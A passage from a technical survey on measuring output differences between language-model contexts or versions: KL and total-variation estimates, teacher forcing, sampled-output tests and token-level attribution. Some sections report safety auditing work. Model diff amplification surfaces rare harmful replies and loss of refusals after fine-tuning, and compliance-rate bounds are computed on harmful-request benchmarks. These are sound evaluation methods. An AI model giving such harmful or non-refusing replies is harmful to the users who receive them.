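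For example, a model in context A might write "Yes" or "No" with equal probability and then stop. In context B, it opens with "Yes" a quarter of the time and always stops there. Otherwise it opens with "No", then stops a third of the time and adds an explanation the rest of the time. The bare replies "Yes" and "No" each have probability 0.5 in A and 0.25 in B, so the log ratio is ln 2, or 0.69, for both, and the simple estimate is exactly right every time. The sum of full divergences also averages 0.69, but it is 0.14 for "Yes" and 1.24 for "No".

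Such cases seem to be unusual in practice. Re and colleagues, who also compared pairs of models, found that the sum reduced the variance in every configuration they tested for KL and related measures. At best, it was as precise as the simple estimate with 17 times as many responses. They also recommend a weighted mixture of the two estimates, which is never less precise than the simple one when the best weight is used. Researchers can estimate this weight from the same responses without biasing the result.

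### Text from another writer

In the refusal example, the choice of forced text doesn't affect the sum, because the two contexts' next-token distributions differ only at the first position, before any of the text. Suppose instead that the model sometimes refuses even after "Sure" ("Sure, but I can't…"), with probability 0.9 in context A and 0.1 in context B. The divergence at the second position is then 1.76 nats in texts that open with "Sure" and still zero in texts that open with "Sorry".

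| Forced text | Share opening with "Sure" | Average sum of KL(P_t‖Q_t), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled in context A | 1% | 0.65 |
| Sampled in context B | 50% | 1.52 |
| Compliant answers written by a person | 100% | 2.39 |

Only the first row estimates KL(A‖B). The second row uses text from B but keeps the distributions in the order of KL(A‖B), so it doesn't estimate KL(B‖A), which is 2.49 nats.

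*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) makes the same point about comparing a student model with its teacher: such crossed pairings generally match neither sequence-level divergence, so their values don't measure how far apart the two models' responses are. Crossed pairings can still be good training objectives. Students trained to minimise the KL with the teacher's distribution first reached 71–73% accuracy on three reasoning tasks, whether the text came from the teacher or from the student (the crossed case).

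With text from any other source, the result is an average of local differences along that text. It measures how differently the model would continue in the two contexts if the response had begun this way, but not how likely that beginning is. This is sometimes what the researcher wants. Vegeto used passages from novels, *On the Origin of Species* and a programming tutorial to find where those passages depended on what came before. Studies of safety training sometimes use harmful answers that the model would rarely write itself. A sample of 50 responses from context A has a 61% chance of containing none that open with "Sure", and would then miss the difference in how often the model turns back after that opening.

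Researchers can also accidentally use text from a third distribution by sampling at one temperature and scoring at another. If they sample in context A at a temperature of 0.5, the share of responses that open with "Sure" falls from 1% to about 0.01%. If they always take the most likely token, the share falls to zero. The chain rule applies only if the scoring settings match the sampling settings.

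Amini and colleagues describe a correction for text from a known distribution, such as an earlier version of a model. It multiplies each response's sum by a weight. The weight is the response's probability under the intended distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. In the example, responses sampled in context B get a weight of 1.98 if they open with "Sorry" and an average weight of 0.02 if they open with "Sure". This lowers the result from 1.52 to 0.65.

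The correction works less well when the distributions are far apart. A log ratio of 6.76 nats, the average in the film-review experiment, corresponds to a weight of about 860, so a few responses can dominate the estimate. The correction can't be used for text written by a person, because nobody knows the probability that the person would have written that exact text.

### A limit on what a judge can find

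The sequence-level divergence limits how differently a judge can rate the responses from the two contexts. Suppose a judge reads each response without seeing which context produced it and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the response is a refusal. A "yes" is an event, so its rates in the two contexts differ by at most the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that distance in turn:

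| yes rate in A − yes rate in B | ≤ TV(A, B) ≤ √( KL(A‖B) / 2 ).

The limit is the same for every such judge, whether a person, a program or another language model. It also applies to the difference in average score if the judge gives scores between 0 and 1.

In the original refusal example, the limit is √(0.637/2), or 0.56. The refusal rates are 0.99 and 0.50, so the true gap is 0.49. Since the contexts differ only in how often the model refuses, no other question could have a larger gap. KL(B‖A) also gives a valid limit, but it is 1.61 nats here, so the limit is weaker, at 0.90.

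Once the divergence reaches 2 nats, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because two rates can never differ by more than 1. A response that averages 0.01 nats per token reaches 2 nats after 200 tokens. The film-review models, at 6.76 nats, are far above that level.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, derive a related limit for judges who see only short excerpts. They compare a model with the distribution of its training text, which is closer to comparing two models than two contexts. Their judge sees the beginning of a text and then k more tokens, which come from either source. For texts of n tokens, with the gap averaged over all starting points, the limit is

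√( k · KL(A‖B) / (2n) ).

This limit equals √(kd/2), where k is the excerpt length in tokens and d is the mean of the per-token divergences. The mean therefore limits the difference a judge can find in an excerpt from a random place, whereas the limit for a whole response depends on their sum. For 10-token excerpts in the refusal example, the limit is 0.18, but the true average gap is 0.005 because only excerpts that start at the first token show any difference.

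These limits require the sequence-level divergence, and using a sum of per-position divergences from arbitrary forced text instead can give a limit that is too low. Suppose the model opens with "Sure" 99% of the time in both contexts and with "Sorry" otherwise. After "Sure", it writes working code with probability 0.99 in context A and 0.5 in context B. After "Sorry", its next-token distributions are the same in both contexts. If the forced text is a refusal that begins with "Sorry", the divergence is zero at every position and the formula gives a limit of zero. But a judge who tests the code would find that the success rates differ by 0.49.

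The measurement can also overstate how much context changes the model's behaviour. The next-token distributions under two contexts may differ by many nats along a text that the model would almost never write in either context, even though its actual responses are nearly identical in both.

### Scoring each side's own text

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use what they call a matched design, in which each side's text is scored with that side's distribution first. They compare two models: Gemma-3-12B-IT and a version that they trained to make fewer false claims. Both models answered the same set of factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another language model, checked the claims in the answers using web search. The researchers then averaged the per-token divergence separately over supported and unsupported claims:

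| Text from | Direction | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | KL(original‖trained) | 0.0127 | 0.0166 |
| Trained model | KL(trained‖original) | 0.0151 | 0.0187 |

The two models' predictions differ more on unsupported claims, where training should have changed them, whichever model wrote the text. If only one model had written the text, the pattern might have been peculiar to that model's answers. The size of the difference is less certain. It is 31% on the original model's text and 24% on the trained model's in these figures, but the paper's main text gives 10–20%, and Prasad and colleagues warn of large variation between training runs.

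Each row pairs the text with the direction of divergence that the chain rule requires. But the figures are averages over selected tokens, so they do not estimate the sequence-level divergence or limit what a judge could find. Doing either would require summing the divergences at every position of each response, including the words between the claims.

The same design works for two system prompts. Replies are sampled under each prompt and scored with that prompt's distribution first in the KL divergence. In the example where the model sometimes turns back after "Sure", this would give estimates of 0.65 nats for KL(A‖B) and 2.49 nats for KL(B‖A).

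The two estimates in the matched design differ in both the text and the direction of the KL divergence, so either or both could cause a gap between them, such as the one between 0.0127 and 0.0151 on supported claims. A researcher can separate the two effects by computing the divergence in both directions on both sets of text. This requires no further runs of the model, because the same pair of next-token distributions gives the divergence in either direction.

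## Comparison with sampled outputs

A researcher can also sample responses from the model in each context and compare them, instead of feeding in a fixed text. This method does not require access to probabilities, so it works on commercial services that return only text. It also gives results in familiar measures, such as the share of questions answered correctly or requests refused.

### Scores, judges and statistical tests

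Suppose a new system prompt raises a model's refusal rate from 50% to 52%, and a judge labels each reply as a refusal or not. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, a researcher needs about 9,800 independent replies under each condition. If the first token determines whether the model refuses, the researcher can measure the same change with two runs of the model, as a divergence of 0.0008 nats. But the researcher can't tell from the divergence alone that the change involves refusals.

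A judge needs a question. When nobody knows what might have changed, a statistical test can compare the two sets of texts as a whole. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test that works for changed prompts and for changed models:

1. Sample k responses to the original prompt and k to the altered one.
2. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
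3. Compute the similarity of every pair of original responses, and of every original response with every altered one.
4. Measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these two collections of similarity scores. This is the effect size.
5. Shuffle all 2k responses into two random groups many times and repeat the calculation. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles with an effect at least as large as the real one.

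The divergence in step 4 is between distributions of similarity scores, so its value isn't comparable with a Jensen-Shannon divergence between next-token distributions. The test uses embeddings so that it ignores differences in wording that don't change the meaning. Rauba and colleagues give the example of two medical answers, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". A prompt that moved probability from one wording to the other would produce a large divergence at the first token and almost no difference in the embeddings. A non-significant result therefore means only that the test found no difference in meaning, and the two distributions may still differ.

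Other tests use different summaries of the text. Prompt Detective checks whether a service is using a known system prompt. It samples several responses to each of many tasks under the known prompt and under the service's actual prompt, then compares their average embeddings. *Don't Change My View* (2025) adapts this method to look for ideological bias. *You've Changed* (2025) tests for changes to the model itself by comparing the distributions of linguistic features in text generated before and after a suspected modification.

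With enough samples, any of these tests can detect a difference that doesn't matter. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) therefore has the user supply a set of rewordings that should make no difference, and designs the test so that it rarely reports a change for them. These rewordings serve the same purpose as the ordinary-word control in a teacher-forced study.

| | Teacher-forced divergence | Sampled-output comparison |
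|---|---|---|
| Cost | Two runs per forced text | Many generated responses per side, and often a judge |
| Access needed | Next-token probabilities | Text only |
| Small shifts | Measurable down to the noise floor | Hidden by sampling error unless the samples are large |
| Rare outputs | Measurable if the forced text leads to them, but they add little to an average | Absent from most samples |
| Interpretation | A size in nats, with no indication of what changed | A rate or score for a chosen property |

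### How many queries a full comparison takes

A judge that asks one fixed yes-or-no question can estimate the difference in "yes" rates between two contexts to within ε using on the order of 1/ε² responses of any length. The total variation distance between the distributions of whole responses is harder to estimate because it is the largest difference that any yes-or-no question could reveal.

Price and colleagues worked out how many queries this takes. Each query gives the model the beginning of a text and returns either the next-token distribution (full access) or a single token drawn from it (sample access). For responses of n tokens, with K possible next tokens at each position, their methods need on the order of n/ε² queries with full access and n²K/ε² with sample access, ignoring logarithmic factors. The mathematics covers any two distributions over texts, so it applies to two contexts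 as well as two models. Their experiments compare different software serving the same model.

The full-access result rests on an identity. If A(y) and B(y) are the probabilities of response y in the two contexts, then

TV(A, B) = E_{y∼A} [ max( 0, 1 − B(y)/A(y) ) ].

Each sampled response contributes a number between 0 and 1, so the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, and about 1/ε² responses are enough for an error of ε. A response of n tokens takes n queries to generate and 2n to score. By the paper's formula, an estimate within 0.05 of the truth with 90% probability takes 600 responses, or 900,000 queries at 500 tokens each. Price and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the n/ε² rate in the worst case, because two distributions may differ only at the end of long, specific token sequences that take about n queries to find.

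With samples only, the researcher has to estimate each probability by drawing tokens repeatedly from the same position and counting them. With r draws per position, the relative variance of each estimated probability is about K/r. A response's probability is a product of n of these estimates, so the relative variance grows to about nK/r. Keeping it under control takes about nK draws at each of the n positions, or n²K per response, and 1/ε² responses bring the total to n²K/ε². (Making every response's estimate accurate to within ε would cost another factor of 1/ε². Price and colleagues avoid this by combining many rough estimates with a few precise ones that correct their bias.)

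The two formulas differ by a factor of nK, which is 10,000 for 500-token responses with 20 possible next tokens. This factor is only a rough guide, because the formulas describe rates of growth and a better sampling method might remove one factor of n. In an artificial test case with 128 binary tokens, sampling needed about 600 times as many queries as full access to reach a typical error of 0.05. The gap was wider on real text. The least likely token in a typical response had a probability of about 0.0008, so estimating it takes more than 1,000 draws. A simple sampling method recovered only a small part of the distance between the two programs, even with 250,000 draws per response.

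Even this kind of sampling requires the researcher to be able to restart the model from any point in a text. Most sampled-output comparisons use only complete, independent responses. With such responses, testing whether two distributions over n binary tokens are identical takes on the order of 2^(n/2) responses in the worst case, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 tokens. Practical tests need far fewer because they reduce each response to a verdict, a feature or an embedding, but they cannot detect any difference that the reduction removes.

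### Why Price and colleagues prefer total variation

Researchers have usually compared language models using KL divergence, largely because it has a chain rule. Total variation has no such rule, so Price and colleagues had to find another way to estimate it.

They think total variation distance is worth the effort because KL divergence can be infinite when the observable difference is tiny. Suppose one version of a model produces a certain word in one response out of a million, and the other has a filter that blocks it. The total variation distance is one in a million, but KL(unfiltered ‖ filtered) is infinite. No finite sample can rule this out, since the blocked word may never appear in it. Total variation also has a concrete meaning for single responses. A distance of 0.01 means that the two versions' outputs can be paired so that they are identical 99% of the time.

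Its upper limit of 1 has a cost, though, as Price and colleagues acknowledge: total variation cannot distinguish large changes from very large ones. Suppose every token is an independent choice between two words, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 in one context and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other:

| Response length | KL(A‖B), in nats | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1.0 | 0.52 |
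| 500 tokens | 10.2 | 0.98 |

At 500 tokens, the total variation distance is close to its maximum of 1, although no single choice has shifted by more than ten percentage points. Total variation therefore suits comparisons where the expected difference is small, such as two ways of serving the same weights. Two quite different system prompts may both have a distance close to 1 from the original prompt, so the distance can't be used to rank them.

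Total variation distances also depend on the measurement conditions. Across six prompts, the distance between vLLM and SGLang ranged from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for a story. The model gave the tokens it generated an average probability of 0.70 for the code and 0.54 for the story, and the two programs' predictions differed less when the model was more confident.

### Rare responses that sampling misses

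If a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of finding none. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to bring such replies to the surface by comparing two models. At every step of generation, it takes the scores that the model gives to each token before and after some training, and exaggerates the change:

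amplified score = score after + α · ( score after − score before ).

The program draws the next token from the amplified scores, adds it to the context of both models and repeats. If training raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 and left the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, amplification with α = 0.3 raises it further, to about 0.02. This doubling is modest, but it compounds over a response that contains many such tokens.

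Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, tested this on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct after fine-tuning it on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user wrote that she'd had enough of her husband and asked what to do, a language-model judge rated about 1 in 10,000 replies harmful. With amplification at α = 0.3, the rate was 1 in 30. At these rates, a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply requires about 30,000 ordinary samples or 89 amplified ones.

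Amplification also detected a change early in training. Before a round of reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B refused a request to say something hurtful in all 50,000 samples, and after the full round it complied in about 1 in 100. After 5% of the training, it still refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples but complied in 1 in 25 amplified samples. Goodfire used an α of 20 at that stage because the change was so small.

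These rates don't describe either model. Goodfire presents the method as a way to find unwanted behaviours and warns that it overestimates how common they are. Setting α too high also makes the text incoherent. The same formula could compare one model under two system prompts, but Goodfire's experiments all compare different models.

An average divergence over ordinary replies might not have revealed the harmful behaviour either. If training raises the probability of a harmful opening from one in a million to one in 10,000, the divergence at that position, with the trained model as the first argument, is about 0.0004 nats. This is similar to the noise floor of a busy server. The next-token distributions contain the information, but making it stand out requires something like amplification, or forced text that begins with the harmful opening.

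### Errors that forced text hides

Model editing changes a small part of a model's weights to teach it a new fact, for example that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. Researchers often test an edit by feeding the model the target answer and checking at each position whether its top prediction is the correct next token. This test uses teacher forcing, but it compares the model's predictions with a reference answer rather than with another distribution.

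Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that such tests greatly exaggerate how often edits succeed. They edited models one fact at a time to correct wrong answers. The usual tests gave success rates of about 96%, but when Llama-2-7b-chat had to answer the same kind of question in realistic conditions, the average success rate across six editing methods was 38.5%.

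Forced tokens were only one of four differences between the tests. Yang and colleagues also ran controlled experiments on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 questions and five editing methods. Averaging their results over the methods shows how the score falls as the test becomes more realistic:

| Test conditions, each added to those above | Average score |
|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 0.97 |
| Task instructions before the question | 0.80 |
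| Free generation instead of forced tokens | 0.61 |
| Language-model judge instead of the share of matching tokens | 0.54 |
| Model decides when to stop, instead of being cut off at the target's length | 0.34 |

Forced tokens stop errors from building up. Removing them lowers scores by 19 points with task instructions but by only 4 without instructions, because the edited models then make few mistakes that could build up. The GRACE method's score falls the most, from 0.41 to 0.04 with instructions.

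Letting the model decide when to stop lowers the score about as much as removing the forced tokens does, and by 61 points when there are no task instructions. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the winner of the first Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. This kind of failure doesn't show up in a forced text, which ends where the target answer ends. A divergence measurement can miss it too, unless it keeps the end-of-turn marker in the distributions and scores the position after the last word.

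The size of the gap varies in later results. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, applied thousands of edits in succession to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AlphaEdit, one of the editing methods, had a success rate of 0.91 with forced tokens and 0.60 in free generation, but two methods that had almost completely failed scored slightly higher in free generation. The gap also doesn't always change which method looks best. *KLOD* (2026) repeated its evaluation with free generation on 500 cases and reached the same main conclusions.

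Forced tokens can also reveal the rest of an answer. After "Massachusetts", a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects tests of whether an edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged, in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* They asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 questions from a standard dataset, and a language-model judge found that 67% of its answers disagreed with the dataset's. On those questions, the model still predicted 37.6% of the dataset's answer tokens correctly under teacher forcing, slightly less than the 40.6% on questions where its answers agreed.

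Liu and colleagues then edited the model with five different strengths of a penalty that protects unrelated knowledge. On the same dataset, the two ways of measuring the side effects gave very different pictures:

| Penalty | Correct tokens under teacher forcing | KL(before‖after) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 39.4% | 0.05 |
| Middle | 43.4% | 0.66 |
| Weakest | 42.9% | 1.03 |

The token score was slightly higher with the weakest penalty than with the strongest, while the KL divergence between the two models was about twenty times higher. So the token score was insensitive because it checked predictions against a reference answer, and comparing whole distributions avoided this problem. However, Liu and colleagues computed the divergence only at the last token of the question, so it would miss changes that appear later in an answer.

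The build-up of errors is a problem for teacher forcing when the forced text is an answer that the edited model might never write. Teacher forcing can still be useful with text that the edited model generated itself, because that text includes the model's mistakes and whatever follows from them. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) used such text as a partial remedy, after an edit that had helped under teacher forcing on an Arabic handwriting task lowered the score by 0.012 in free generation.

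### Sampling on one side and rescoring on both

A hybrid method samples responses in one context and then uses teacher forcing to compute their probabilities in both contexts. Sampling limits the comparison to texts the model itself writes, and the probabilities make small differences measurable. The chain-rule estimate of KL(A‖B) and the full-access estimate of total variation by Price and colleagues both use this method.

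In the earlier example, a model refuses with probability 0.99 in context A and 0.5 in context B, and the contexts otherwise give the same predictions. A refusal sampled in A contributes 1 − 0.5/0.99, or 0.495, to the total variation estimate. A compliant reply contributes zero because it is more likely in B. The average contribution over replies sampled in A is 0.99 × 0.495 = 0.49, which is the true distance. A sample containing only refusals still gives 0.495, because any probability that B adds to compliant replies must come from refusals.

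The hybrid can also give an upper limit on how much a judge's results could change, without sampling or judging anything in the second context. The limit from total variation allows the same change whatever the original rate, so it is loose for rare events. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026) derive a tighter limit in *Integral Probability Boundaries*. They sample responses from the original distribution, compute how many times more likely each is under the new one, and sort them from the largest ratio to the smallest. If the judge said "yes" to 1% of the original responses, the worst case is that these were the 1% with the largest ratios, and the sum of their weights gives the highest possible new rate.

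In the refusal example, compliant replies are 50 times as likely in B as in A. A property found in 0.1% of replies in A could therefore appear in at most 5% of replies in B. The limit from total variation would be 49.1%.

Kulynych and Asoodeh tested this by comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its original software with three other ways of serving it, using harmful requests from three benchmarks. For the same weights served through vLLM, the limits on the compliance rate on one benchmark, StrongREJECT, were within 5 percentage points of the original rate. For two versions with lower-precision weights, the limits were too wide to be very useful, though they could still indicate that a new audit is needed.

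Unlike the total variation estimate, these limits can fail badly if the sample contains no examples of what the new context makes more likely. A sample of 50 replies from context A will often contain only refusals, all with the same ratio. Rescaling the ratios to average one then sets every ratio to one, and the limits would wrongly imply that no rate can change. Drawing half the responses from each context reduces this risk and keeps every weight at or below 2. This requires generating text from both contexts, but the judge still only has to read the responses from one of them.

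## Which tokens carry the divergence

The total divergence for a text is a sum over positions, and the divergence at each position is a sum over the vocabulary. A small share of the positions or tokens often accounts for much of the total. The choice of which ones to count therefore affects both the size of the result and whether the change appears to be in style, formatting or subject matter.

### Style words in aligned models

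An early study of where divergence falls compared two models. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, took base models, which had only learned to predict text, and "aligned" versions that further training had turned into assistants. The aligned model answered 1,000 queries, always choosing its most likely token. The researchers then fed each answer to the base model and looked up where the aligned model's choice ranked among the base model's predictions:

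| Category | Rank in the base model | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2 or 3 | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4 or lower | 7.8% |

Lin and colleagues found that 5–7% of tokens were shifted in each of three pairs of models. Many of the shifted tokens are stylistic, such as "Thank" in a polite opening, "However" before a caveat and "Remember" before closing advice. Others begin refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carry knowledge were mostly unshifted, including the answer "Chihuahua" in one reply. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment training mainly teaches a style and the knowledge comes from the base model.

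The categories use only token ranks, so a larger shift in category doesn't always mean a larger KL divergence. Suppose the aligned model gives its top token a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives the same token 0.4, which is still the base model's highest probability. The position counts as unshifted, but the divergence is at least 0.86 nats. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other model reverses them, the position counts as marginal, but the divergence is only 0.0008 nats.

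As in the tests of model editing, the forced text also helps. The base model can give the right answer after "Thank you for asking! The", but without such an opening it may repeat the question or make up new ones.

### Sum, mean, median and upper tail

*Sparse but Critical* measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between Qwen2.5-32B and versions of it after reinforcement learning. The forced texts were the trained models' own solutions to competition mathematics problems. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for one trained under tighter constraints. The main measurements use truncated distributions, which could inflate these percentages because the divergence is exactly zero whenever both models keep only the same single token. But the pattern held when the researchers estimated the full distributions.

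Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, changed the same base model's predictions at far more positions, so this sparsity isn't a general result of training.

When a change is sparse, the choice of summary matters. Here are three ways for a 1,000-token text to have a total divergence of 20 nats:

| Where the divergence falls | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Positions above 0.05 nats |
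|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats at every position | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0% |
| 0.2 nats at 100 positions | 0.02 | 0 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 5 nats at 4 positions | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.4% |

The sum and the mean are the same in all three cases. The median is different in the first case but the same in the other two. The four large changes make up less than 5% of the text, so they would show up in the maximum but not in the 95th percentile.

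*When Mean CE Fails* (2026) discusses a similar problem with a single model's loss on test text, where a small number of very badly predicted tokens dominates the mean. It proposes the median as a measure of typical tokens and the 95th percentile as a check on the tail. A study of divergence needs the tail figure even more, because the tail may contain the effect that the researcher is looking for. (*Sparse but Critical* also swapped tokens between its models, and found that a few divergent positions account for much of the gain in accuracy.)

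The divergence between contexts can be just as uneven. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies a training method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution. Before any training, the researchers sampled solutions from each model given only the problem. They then used the same model to score those tokens with and without extra material in the prompt, such as a reference solution. The KL divergence takes the distribution with the extra material as its first argument, but the text was sampled without that material, so summing the divergence over tokens doesn't estimate a sequence-level divergence.

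Over the first 128 tokens of Qwen3-4B's solutions, the mean divergence was 0.25 nats, with a standard deviation of about 1.07. Since KL divergence is never negative, a standard deviation four times the mean implies many small values and a few large ones.

The large values tend to fall where the model is uncertain. A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H(P) = −Σₓ P(x) ln P(x),

which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. In eight model settings, the fifth of positions with the highest entropy carried 46–60% of the total KL divergence. In Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, the mean was 0.349 nats in that fifth and 0.002 in the fifth with the lowest entropy.

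The quadratic approximation from earlier helps explain this. If a prefix raises one token's score by 1, the divergence is roughly ½p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This is 0.125 nats when p is 0.5 and 0.005 nats when p is 0.99, so the same increase in score produces about 25 times as much divergence in the first case.

The log ratio, which takes less compute and uses only the token that occurs, is even more concentrated. The same fifth of positions accounted for 60–76% of its total absolute size. Switching from the full divergence to the log ratio therefore also gives more weight to uncertain positions.

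Large changes can also occur where entropy is low. In *Sparse but Critical*, the positions that DAPO changed most included some where the base model had been confident.

### First token, whole response or prompt text

Scoring only the first token of the reply takes little compute and needs no forced reply. It captures the whole effect in the earlier refusal example but misses any change that appears later in a reply.

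The measured divergence depends on where scoring stops. Li, Xue and colleagues measured an average across five models of 0.287 nats per token in the first 128 tokens of a solution and 0.048 between tokens 4,096 and 6,144. One study could therefore report an effect six times as large as another study of the same extra context, just because it scored less of the text. Qwen3-4B's answers to competition problems averaged about 17,800 tokens in thinking mode, but most of their other measurements stop at 1,024 tokens and so mostly describe how solutions begin.

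Stopping early can also miss a second, smaller peak. In *Sparse but Critical*, the average divergence between models was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little near the end. The paper links this rise to changes in how the model formats and ends its answer.

Some measurements score the prompt text. If two system prompts precede the same user message, the divergence along that message measures how differently the model predicts the user's words under each prompt. This can be useful, as in the earlier study of role labels, but in ordinary use the model doesn't write the user's messages. Pooling the message with the reply can also hide a change in the reply. If the divergence averages 0.001 nats per token over a 900-token message and 0.1 over a 100-token reply, the pooled mean is about 0.011.

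### Assigning the divergence to tokens

Saying that the word "the" carries a lot of divergence can mean two things. It may mean that the divergence is high at positions where "the" comes next in the forced text. *Sparse but Critical* sorts its positions this way. Or it may mean that the term for "the" in the sum over the vocabulary is large, whatever word comes next.

The second meaning is difficult to apply to KL divergence because individual terms can be negative. In the earlier example with P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the first token's term is 0.236 nats, or 277% of the 0.085 total. Adding Q(x) − P(x) to each term makes every term non-negative and leaves the total unchanged, because the additions sum to zero over the whole vocabulary. In the example, the terms become 0.036, 0.019 and 0.031, or 42%, 22% and 36% of the total. The Jensen-Shannon divergence needs no such correction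 if each token's two halves are added together, because the resulting terms are never negative.

Negative terms also matter when a researcher limits the influence of single tokens. In training, Li, Xue and colleagues cap each vocabulary term at 0.05 nats before summing. In the three-token example, this cuts the first term from 0.236 to 0.05 nats, which makes the sum −0.10. The capped sum was also negative early in their training of Qwen3-4B, when it averaged −0.009 nats while the full divergence averaged 0.137. Because a capped sum can be negative, it isn't a divergence, though it can still be a usable training loss.

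A token's total divergence also depends on how often it occurs. Suppose "the" occurs 50 times with 0.05 nats at each position, and a decisive word occurs once with 2 nats. "The" has the larger total, 2.5 nats. *Sparse but Critical* reports that "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, even though the divergence was low at the great majority of places where it occurred.

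### Connecting words and film titles

Li, Xue and colleagues summed the divergence for each vocabulary token. The tokens with large totals were often punctuation, delimiters, "the", LaTeX markers (code for typesetting formulas) and words that open a step in an argument, such as "Let", "So", "We" and "I".

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* found nearly the opposite, although it also compares one model in two contexts. The two conversations differed only in whether the user's messages hinted at race, gender or age, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration, and both ended with the same request for five films. In the high-divergence cases the researchers inspected, 20 tokens carried more than 90% of the Jensen-Shannon divergence at the first position of the answer. These tokens were the first pieces of titles associated with the hinted group,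 not function words.

Token position probably explains much of the contrast. The request allowed only a title and year on each line, so the first token of the answer had to begin a title and was very unlikely to be "So" or "Let". In a mathematical solution, the preceding forced text already fixes much of the content. After "3 × 4 =", for example, the model predicts "12" in both contexts. The next token is less constrained at the start of a sentence or step, where connecting words and delimiters occur.

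The tasks differ too. A hint about the user can change which film to recommend. A reference solution can change how the model writes, especially since the prompt that contained it also told the model to use its own words, explore different approaches and backtrack if necessary. Other kinds of extra context, averaged over ten models, suggest that the effect is only partly about the answer:

| Extra context | Mean KL, in nats | Positions above 0.05 nats | Same top token |
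|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 0.016 | 2.9% | 98.0% |
| Unrelated problem with its solution | 0.054 | 14.9% | 95.0% |
| Reference solution | 0.108 | 20.3% | 93.3% |
| Reference solution and longer reasoning | 0.179 | 30.8% | 90.6% |

An unrelated problem moved the predictions more than three times as much as the correct answer did. A formatting setting could have a larger effect than any of these. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. For Qwen3-1.7B, the mean divergence was 0.144 nats when both contexts used this mode and 0.468 nats when it was switched off in the context with the solution. Li, Xue and colleagues see the list of punctuation and connecting words as further evidence that such a mismatch mainly transfers a way of reasoning.

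The two results also differ partly because they use different counting methods. Common tokens add more to a total over thousands of positions because they appear more often, but this doesn't happen when each conversation contributes a single position. The film result also describes only selected cases with a high divergence, so it doesn't show which tokens accounted for the smaller divergences in the rest.

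Neither study varied the task and the position separately, so the evidence can't show how much each contributes. Scoring every token of the film lists would help. For example, both contexts would probably predict "Panther" after "Black", and the remaining differences might lie at punctuation or at the start of the next title.

### Dividing by the entropies

Since uncertain positions tend to have a high divergence, a researcher may want to find places where each side is confident but they disagree. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, do this by dividing the divergence at each position by the sum of the two entropies:

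score = KL(P‖Q) / ( H(P) + H(Q) ).

Suppose one model writes formulas between double dollar signs 99% of the time, and the other uses single dollar signs 99% of the time. The KL divergence is 4.5 nats and each entropy is 0.056 nats, so the score is about 40. If 50 equally likely names take the place of each symbol, the KL divergence is still 4.5 nats, but each entropy rises to 3.97 nats and the score falls to 0.57.

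Kempf and colleagues tried this on the stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They fed responses from one version to both, estimated the scores from the 20 most likely tokens and selected the positions with the highest scores. They then sampled 20 short continuations from each version at each of these positions and asked a language model to describe the differences.

The differences were mostly in formatting or minor wording. Given the opening of one algebra answer, the preview version used double dollar signs in all 20 continuations, while the stable version used single ones in all 20. Elsewhere, one version wrote headings where the other used bold text. The formatting changes also showed up in a separate count, where the share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. But the method didn't find the more interesting differences in behaviour the researchers had hoped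 for.

Kempf and colleagues suggest that token-level methods may struggle to produce abstract descriptions of behaviour. The correction probably contributed to this, because it favours choices that each model makes with near certainty, and formatting conventions are often of this kind. A more cautious tone could appear in many words, none of them nearly certain, so it would score low at each position. The film recommendations would also rank low if the model were choosing among many titles.

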